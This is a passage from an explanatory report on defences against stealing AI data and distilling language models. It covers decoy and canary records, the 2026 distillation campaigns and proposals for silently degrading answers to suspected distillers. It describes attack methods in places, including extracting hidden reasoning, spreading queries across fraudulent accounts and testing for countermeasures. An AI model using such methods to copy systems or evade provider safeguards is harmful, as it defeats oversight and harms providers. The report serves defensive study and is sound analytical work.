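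Adding false entries everywhere would make the graph larger and slower, so AURA looks for the smallest set of items that touches every link. If B is linked to A, C and D, the owner can plant false entries around B alone and still affect all three links. Finding the exact smallest set takes too long for graphs with more than about 150,000 items.

AURA then uses a model that normally predicts missing links to create false links between real items, and a language model to invent new items. It keeps the false entries that most change a language model's answers.

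Wang, Lv and colleagues tested AURA on four datasets with four language models. Without the key, systems using the stolen graph were 4.4% to 5.3% accurate. With the key, the system performed as well as it did with the original graph in every test, though this doesn't mean that every answer was right. AURA increased response times by less than 14%.

The researchers also tried to clean the stolen graph with automatic methods that look for unusual entries. About 80% of the false entries survived, and accuracy rose only to 17.7%. At that accuracy, a thief might do better to ask the language model without the graph.

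The filter works for everyone who uses the owner's service, including an attacker with a customer account, so AURA does not protect against someone who copies the service by collecting its answers.

If the key leaks, a thief can filter the graph as the owner does, and the protection is lost. The owner could encrypt its current graph with a new key, but this wouldn't protect copies already stolen. Wang, Lv and colleagues assume the key stays secret, but they also name dishonest employees as likely thieves, and an employee who can take the graph may be able to take the key too.

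Honest users avoid the false entries only if they always access the data through the filter. Someone who exports part of the graph to a spreadsheet, or restores a backup on another system, could end up with false entries that look real. An owner who lost the key and had no clean backup would, like the thief, be unable to tell the false entries from the real ones.

A thief can also check entries against other sources. This can cost much less than discovering the facts, though Wang, Lv and colleagues argue that anyone with enough experts to check the entries could build the graph from scratch. They cite an estimate that Cyc, a large graph built by experts, cost about $5.71 per fact. If checking a fact cost 50 cents, a thief would save more than 90% of that $5.71, and could check only the entries needed for each question. Automatic web searches would cost less, but they can't confirm facts that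 only the owner knows.

### In the target's training data

A provider can also put false material in the target's training set. Beowulf, a defence published in 2024, adds a dummy class, which is a made-up category that customers have no use for. The provider of the mole classifier might train it on synthetic images labelled "other". This gives the target a more complicated decision boundary, which is harder to copy. Customers are worse off if the target puts their real moles in the made-up category.

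### Records that only prove theft

*SENTINELRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plants documents about things that don't exist, such as a drug called Xylophine-9, in a database. Ordinary users have no reason to ask about Xylophine-9, so they should rarely see the document. The database's owner can ask a suspect service what the drug does, and a service that repeats the invented details has probably copied the database.

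A language model may still guess some details correctly. The researchers put the chance of an accidental match at $p_0 = 0.02$. If $m$ out of $n$ answers match, the probability of at least that many accidental matches is

$$p = \sum_{i=m}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_0^{\,i}(1-p_0)^{n-i}$$

With four questions and two matches, this gives 0.0023, below the researchers' limit of 0.01. They identified stolen databases more than 99% of the time using four questions. Services that had not taken the data gave matching answers to at most 1% of questions.

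An earlier method, RAG-WM, attached false claims to real things, for example that aspirin treats type 2 diabetes. Such claims can mislead anyone who asks about aspirin, and they make theft harder to prove. On one collection of financial documents, a service that had not stolen the data still gave matching answers to 29% of the questions.

Kwok and colleagues usually planted 50 documents in collections of 2,900 to 8.8 million. In one set of tests, the planted documents changed 1.0% of answers about medical documents and none about financial ones. On a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the share of correct answers fell from 49.4% to 49.0%. The effect is larger in small databases. With 50 planted documents among 1,000 real ones, about 10% of ordinary queries retrieved a different set of documents.

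A thief who takes only part of the database may escape detection, because the owner needs at least five matches from 50 questions. The chance of taking at least five planted documents is 97% for a thief who takes a fifth of the documents and 56% for one who takes a tenth.

Kwok and colleagues also tested a thief whose system could search the web. In a mild version of the test, the system used the web as an extra source, while in a stricter one it ignored anything in the database that it couldn't confirm online.

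| Document collection | Planted documents left, mild | Honest questions refused, mild | Planted documents left, strict | Honest questions refused, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 28 of 50 | 20% | 11 of 50 | 42% |
| HotpotQA (encyclopedia articles) | 36 of 50 | 34% | 0 of 50 | 72% |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 48 of 50 | 12% | 7 of 50 | 52% |
| FiQA (finance) | 47 of 50 | 18% | 15 of 50 | 50% |

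Strict checking destroyed the evidence only on HotpotQA, and it made the stolen database much less useful on every dataset. Kwok and colleagues conclude that a thief can't separate invented facts from genuine private ones. However, HotpotQA comes from Wikipedia, so a good search should have confirmed most of its facts. The 72% refusal rate may reflect a poor checker, and a better one might remove planted documents while leaving the stolen database more useful. The result also matters for AURA, because its false entries about real drugs may be easier to disprove than a document about a drug nobody has heard of.

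*From Zero to Hero* (Wu, Huang and Tung, 2024) presents LDSS, a method for finding evidence that a model was trained on stolen tabular data, such as a bank's records of loan applications. LDSS finds combinations of features that no real row comes close to, and fills these gaps with synthetic rows whose label is rare in that part of the data.

Suppose the bank approved 35 of the 40 real applications nearest to a gap and refused the other five. It then adds 40 invented applications in the gap, all marked as refused. Refusals now outnumber approvals in that area by 45 to 35, so a model trained on the table will probably refuse a new application in the gap, while a model trained on other data will probably approve it.

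To test a suspect model, the bank creates new applications in the same gaps and measures the share that get the planted label. It doesn't reuse the invented rows, because a thief could recognise them and change the answers. Wu, Huang and Tung say this share is usually close to 1 for models trained on the leaked table and close to 0 for others, so an owner can set the threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. The test needs only the model's labels, and the researchers tried it on seven types of classifier, including simple ones such as decision trees.

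LDSS is meant to have little effect on accuracy, since it leaves the real rows alone and few real cases should fall in the gaps where it adds invented ones. Those few could get the wrong answer, though, and in medicine they might be patients with unusual combinations of symptoms. An owner who keeps a list of the invented rows can leave them out when training its own model, so only the thief's customers face this risk.

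### Misleading a thief or tracing one

An owner has to spoil a large share of the answers to mislead a thief, but can trace one with a few planted records that hardly anyone will see. AURA misleads thieves by planting false entries around every link in the graph, and honest users depend on a filter to remove them. If the filter failed, those users would get answers as bad as the thief's. SentinelRAG plants records to trace thieves, and if something goes wrong, an honest user might read about a drug that doesn't exist.

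Tracing works only if the owner can query the suspect product. It can't help a drug company whose rival uses the stolen graph only internally, but AURA could still make that graph useless to the rival. Even when tracing works, the owner has to persuade a court or a business partner to act on the evidence, and the thief can keep using the data in the meantime.

An owner who tests many suspects also risks accusing an innocent one. If two matches out of four counted as proof, testing 1,000 innocent services would produce about two false accusations at the assumed 2% rate of accidental matches. The owner can avoid this by asking more questions before accusing anyone. On the medical documents, 47 out of 50 answers matched, which would almost never happen by chance.

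The evidence also has to suit the kind of theft. SentinelRAG can identify someone who took the documents, but an attacker who trains a copy on answers to ordinary questions would collect few of the planted facts, because ordinary questions rarely retrieve them. Similarly, LDSS is designed to detect models trained on the stolen table itself. Of the three, only HoneypotNet is designed to mark a copy made through queries, and it requires the provider to put the trigger into the service its customers use.

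## Deciding what to deploy and what to tell users

Researchers have tested most of these defences on small models, against attacks they ran themselves. Companies that sell large language models have to choose a defence while rivals are already collecting the models' answers, and decide how much to tell their customers.

### The 2026 campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its language model. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Model-Guardian, the image defence, assesses whether to cut off an account after 50,000 queries, so it would not have assessed a typical account in these campaigns.

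Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, payment and request data, and in some cases from what other firms had seen. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider that tests its defence on one model and then launches another may therefore have only a day before attackers switch to the new one.

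On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to American water utilities, gives the advisory's number as AA26-251A and suggests that utilities ask AI vendors how they detect account abuse and data extraction.

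Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer the Chinese government's awareness without direct evidence. One detail in the advisory also looks wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1 came out, so only a later version could have learned from it.

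### What the US agencies recommend

The agencies want providers to detect attacks better, share information with each other and "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". Neither SecureWorld nor Help Net Security mentions decoys or planted records in its summary of the advice.

Most of the changes the agencies suggest keep answers factually correct, but two that Help Net Security lists can make them wrong. A provider can send suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them, or add noise to its outputs under differential privacy, which limits how much any answer reveals. The agencies accept that this noise can make a model less accurate, and suggest combining it with rate limits and monitoring.

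It is less clear how certain a provider should be before it acts. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts. Help Net Security describes weaker models for suspected distillers and altered responses for confirmed ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, writes that the agencies want changes for "high-confidence" malicious requests. A provider that acts on suspicion alone will mislead many more honest customers. The warning signs include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. A new company that runs an automated service overnight could show both.

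The agencies also say providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's responses. But a provider can inform only the evaluators it knows about. An academic who tested the model through an ordinary account might get degraded answers and publish them as the model's normal performance. Evaluators with exempt accounts would have the opposite problem, because they would see better service than some paying customers get.

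### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they use

In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". It did not say whether the safeguards would change the text of an answer, though the leaked "fake_tools" option suggests it has at least considered decoys.

The measures reported since then mostly withhold information, refuse requests or close accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news report, says that Anthropic has stopped older models with weaker protection from reading the hidden reasoning of its newest Claude models. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that sent a request can access the reasoning behind the answer. Anthropic also uses two classifiers to detect attempts to extract the reasoning. It looks for links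 between accounts and has banned tens of thousands of them, some within two hours of a campaign starting.

OpenAI described its own safeguards on 20 November 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, the company trained its new models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning and uses classifiers to check both requests and answers. It also ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if a customer edits an earlier message, the service discards any reasoning that depended on that message. A legitimate program that shortens long conversations by editing old messages could therefore lose useful reasoning. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

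| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | What a wrongly suspected customer notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the content of answers | Possibly in development in February 2026 | Not among the reported measures | Possibly nothing |
| Withholding hidden reasoning | Yes | Yes | Less detail, as for every other customer |
| Refusing requests | Yes | Yes | A blocked request |
| Closing accounts | Yes | Yes | Loss of the service |

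Refusals, account closures and altered answers can all harm honest customers. Customers can see a refusal or a closed account and complain, but they may not notice an altered answer.

### What the companies' results measure

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* also quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range. The range is wide, since an attacker who used to collect 10 million tokens could still get anywhere from 100,000 to 1 million.

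OpenAI reports that automated attackers trying to recover the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning behind the current answer, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards between the two tests, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop. They also combine results from six attacking models, which could hide one that did much better than the rest.

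A low success rate can still yield a lot of data if the attacker makes enough attempts. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges had all been attempts to recover hidden reasoning, a 0.2% success rate would have yielded 26,000 traces, and a 0.9% rate would have yielded 117,000. The attackers in OpenAI's test adapted as they went, so a single attack may have involved many requests, which would lower the yield. Account bans would reduce it further.

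Neither company's figures show how good a copy the attacker could still train. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that a copy's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs and how much computation the attacker has. An attacker that collected ten times the data it needed could lose 90% of it and still train almost the same copy. Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker that can't see the hidden reasoning may still learn enough from summaries.

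KultureGeek notes that Anthropic measured its figures itself, on its own platform and without an independent audit, and that attackers may have moved to other providers. IBTimes UK cites anonymous sources who say Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI. If they are right, total copying fell by less than copying of Anthropic's model did.

Attackers can also get answers without sending queries. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have bought logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. A provider that alters answers only for suspicious accounts would leave the answers in these logs unaltered. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to distil, even if they make copying much more expensive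 or the copies much worse.

The published figures cover users' losses in less detail. Anthropic gives a false positive rate below 0.1% for its safeguards, but neither The Straits Times nor KultureGeek says whether that is a share of requests or of accounts. If it is a share of requests, a customer who sends 10,000 a day might have up to ten blocked. If it is a share of accounts, most customers would never notice, but a few could have requests blocked repeatedly. KultureGeek also reports that some customers had to adapt their software to the new limits on reasoning, and that Anthropic says it turned down revenue from trillions of paid tokens.

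Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers, to make repeated attacks expensive. It charges only when it estimates the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. A customer whose request is blocked by mistake pays without getting an answer, but can at least see the charge and dispute it.

### Making queries expensive instead of changing the answers

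The puzzles in calibrated proof of work, which Dziedzic and colleagues proposed in 2022, also raise the attacker's costs. To solve one, the user's computer has to find a number that gives a suitable result when passed through a hash, a function that scrambles its input unpredictably. If the result has to start with $d$ binary zeros, the average number of guesses is

$$2^d$$

The provider can check the solution with a single calculation. Each extra zero doubles the work, so seven make a puzzle 128 times as hard. To decide who gets the harder puzzles, the provider uses methods from differential privacy to estimate how much each query reveals about the target's training data.

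Dziedzic and colleagues report that this increased the attacker's computation by up to 100 times and made queries take up to twice as long for ordinary users. But computation is cheap. Suppose an ordinary user's puzzle takes one second on one processor core and an attacker's takes 100 seconds. An attacker who sends 16 million queries would need about 444,000 hours of computing. At an assumed five cents per hour, that would cost about $22,000, which a company trying to compete with Anthropic could easily pay.

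Honest users would pay a similar amount in total. A billion ordinary queries at one second each take about 278,000 hours, which would cost about $14,000 at the same hourly price. Someone with an old phone might wait much longer than one second. If the attacker's queries look ordinary enough to get the easy puzzles, all 16 million would cost only about $220.

Proof of work suits a provider that mainly wants to stop small imitators and whose users can tolerate a delay. It also harms a wrongly suspected customer less than altered answers do. A hospital that gets harder puzzles by mistake has to wait, but its doctors still read correct answers, and it can notice the delay and complain.

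### The dispute over silently worse answers

The case for secrecy, as SecureWorld explains it, is that a distiller that learns it has been moved to a worse model can find a way around the change. A visible ban has a similar problem, because it shows the attacker which account to replace, and the agencies say distillers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. If the provider says nothing, the attacker might collect poor data for weeks and discover the problem only after training a copy.

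But a wrongly flagged customer doesn't know anything has changed either, and so has no reason to appeal. A doctor may trust a wrong drug dose because the same service was reliable last month. A programmer may get code that works in a quick test but fails on unusual inputs, because the provider limited the model's reasoning. SecureWorld adds that, with the advisory now public, legitimate heavy users may reasonably wonder whether they are getting worse answers.

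Some honest customers are almost certain to look like attackers. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that some developers, including OpenAI, offer business customers tools for distilling custom models. If a provider misled one of these customers by mistake, the errors would enter the customer's model and reach everyone who uses it.

Secrecy may also deceive honest customers better than it deceives attackers. According to the agencies, the accused companies run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. Suppose the normal model answers 95% of questions correctly and the weaker one 85%. An attacker who asks 200 questions with known answers would expect about 190 correct answers from the normal model and 170 from the weaker one. Chance would seldom move either total by more than ten, so the attacker would usually recognise the weaker model. An honest customer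 who asks ten questions would expect one or two mistakes from the weaker model, but could easily get one from the normal model. The customer also may not know which answers are wrong.

A provider can tell customers that it may alter answers for suspected distillers, what kinds of changes it makes, and how often it has flagged honest customers by mistake, without revealing how its detector works. It gains little by hiding that it alters answers, since the agencies have already recommended this publicly. But disclosing everything would help attackers, who could, for example, stay just below a published score for flagging accounts.

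A reasonable rule would be for the provider to change answers silently only when the facts stay correct, and to refuse openly when it is unwilling to give a correct answer. An open refusal gives attackers some information, but well-funded ones can probably get it anyway. Even a factually correct answer can harm a customer who needs the missing reasoning, so the provider still has to measure that harm.

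### A procedure for deciding

1. List the outputs that users need. The provider should ask customers what they do with each part of an answer, including scores, reasoning and records of the tools the model used. The clinic with the melanoma threshold needs accurate small probabilities, while another customer may read only the label. If nobody needs an output, the provider can withhold it from everyone and may not need to alter anything.

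2. Set a limit on the loss before running any tests. The limit should count harm in the user's terms, such as one changed referral decision per 10,000 patients. The provider should set a separate limit for honest customers whom it wrongly flags. For some uses, such as drug doses, the only acceptable number of deliberately wrong answers is zero, which rules out random labels and reversed scores.

3. Test on real traffic, one group of users at a time. Besides counting the decisions that change when it reruns customers' past queries, the provider can run the detector for a few weeks without acting on its results, and have people check the accounts it flags. Useful groups include new customers, heavy users, people writing in less common languages and those who send mostly difficult cases. Small samples can be misleading here. If none of $n$ independent decisions changes, the provider can be 95%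 confident only that the true rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Confirming a limit of one altered output per 10,000 queries takes 30,000 queries with no altered outputs for each group. Repeated queries from one customer count for less because they tend to resemble each other.

4. Test against an attacker who adapts. *The Distillation Game* found a large gap between passive attackers and those who concentrate on the most useful answers. The provider should include attackers who discard the scores, average repeated queries, rewrite damaged text, split their work across accounts or train further with reinforcement learning. It should also find out how good a copy the attacker could build without the target's answers. Outsiders should run some of the attacks, because other researchers broke several of the defences that had done well in their designers' own tests. If a simpler measure, such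 as returning only labels or limiting new accounts, sets the attacker back as much at less cost to users, the provider should choose that.

5. Provide an appeal that works even when customers can't see the problem. The provider should keep the original version of every altered answer. If it later clears an account, it can tell the customer which answers it changed and send the correct ones, starting with any that could affect someone's health or safety. Someone who did not design the detector should review the case within a fixed time. A customer who paid for wrongly blocked requests should get a refund.

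6. Decide in advance when to switch the defence off. The provider should do so if users' losses exceed the limit from the second step, or if a new attack produces copies nearly as good as those made without the defence. The number of appeals is a poor warning sign, because customers who don't know about altered answers won't complain. People at the company should therefore review a random sample of flagged accounts every week, even when nobody has appealed. The provider should also repeat the tests whenever it launches a model or changes what customers can see, and the defence should switch itself off on a set date unless someone has checked the latest results and chosen to renew it.
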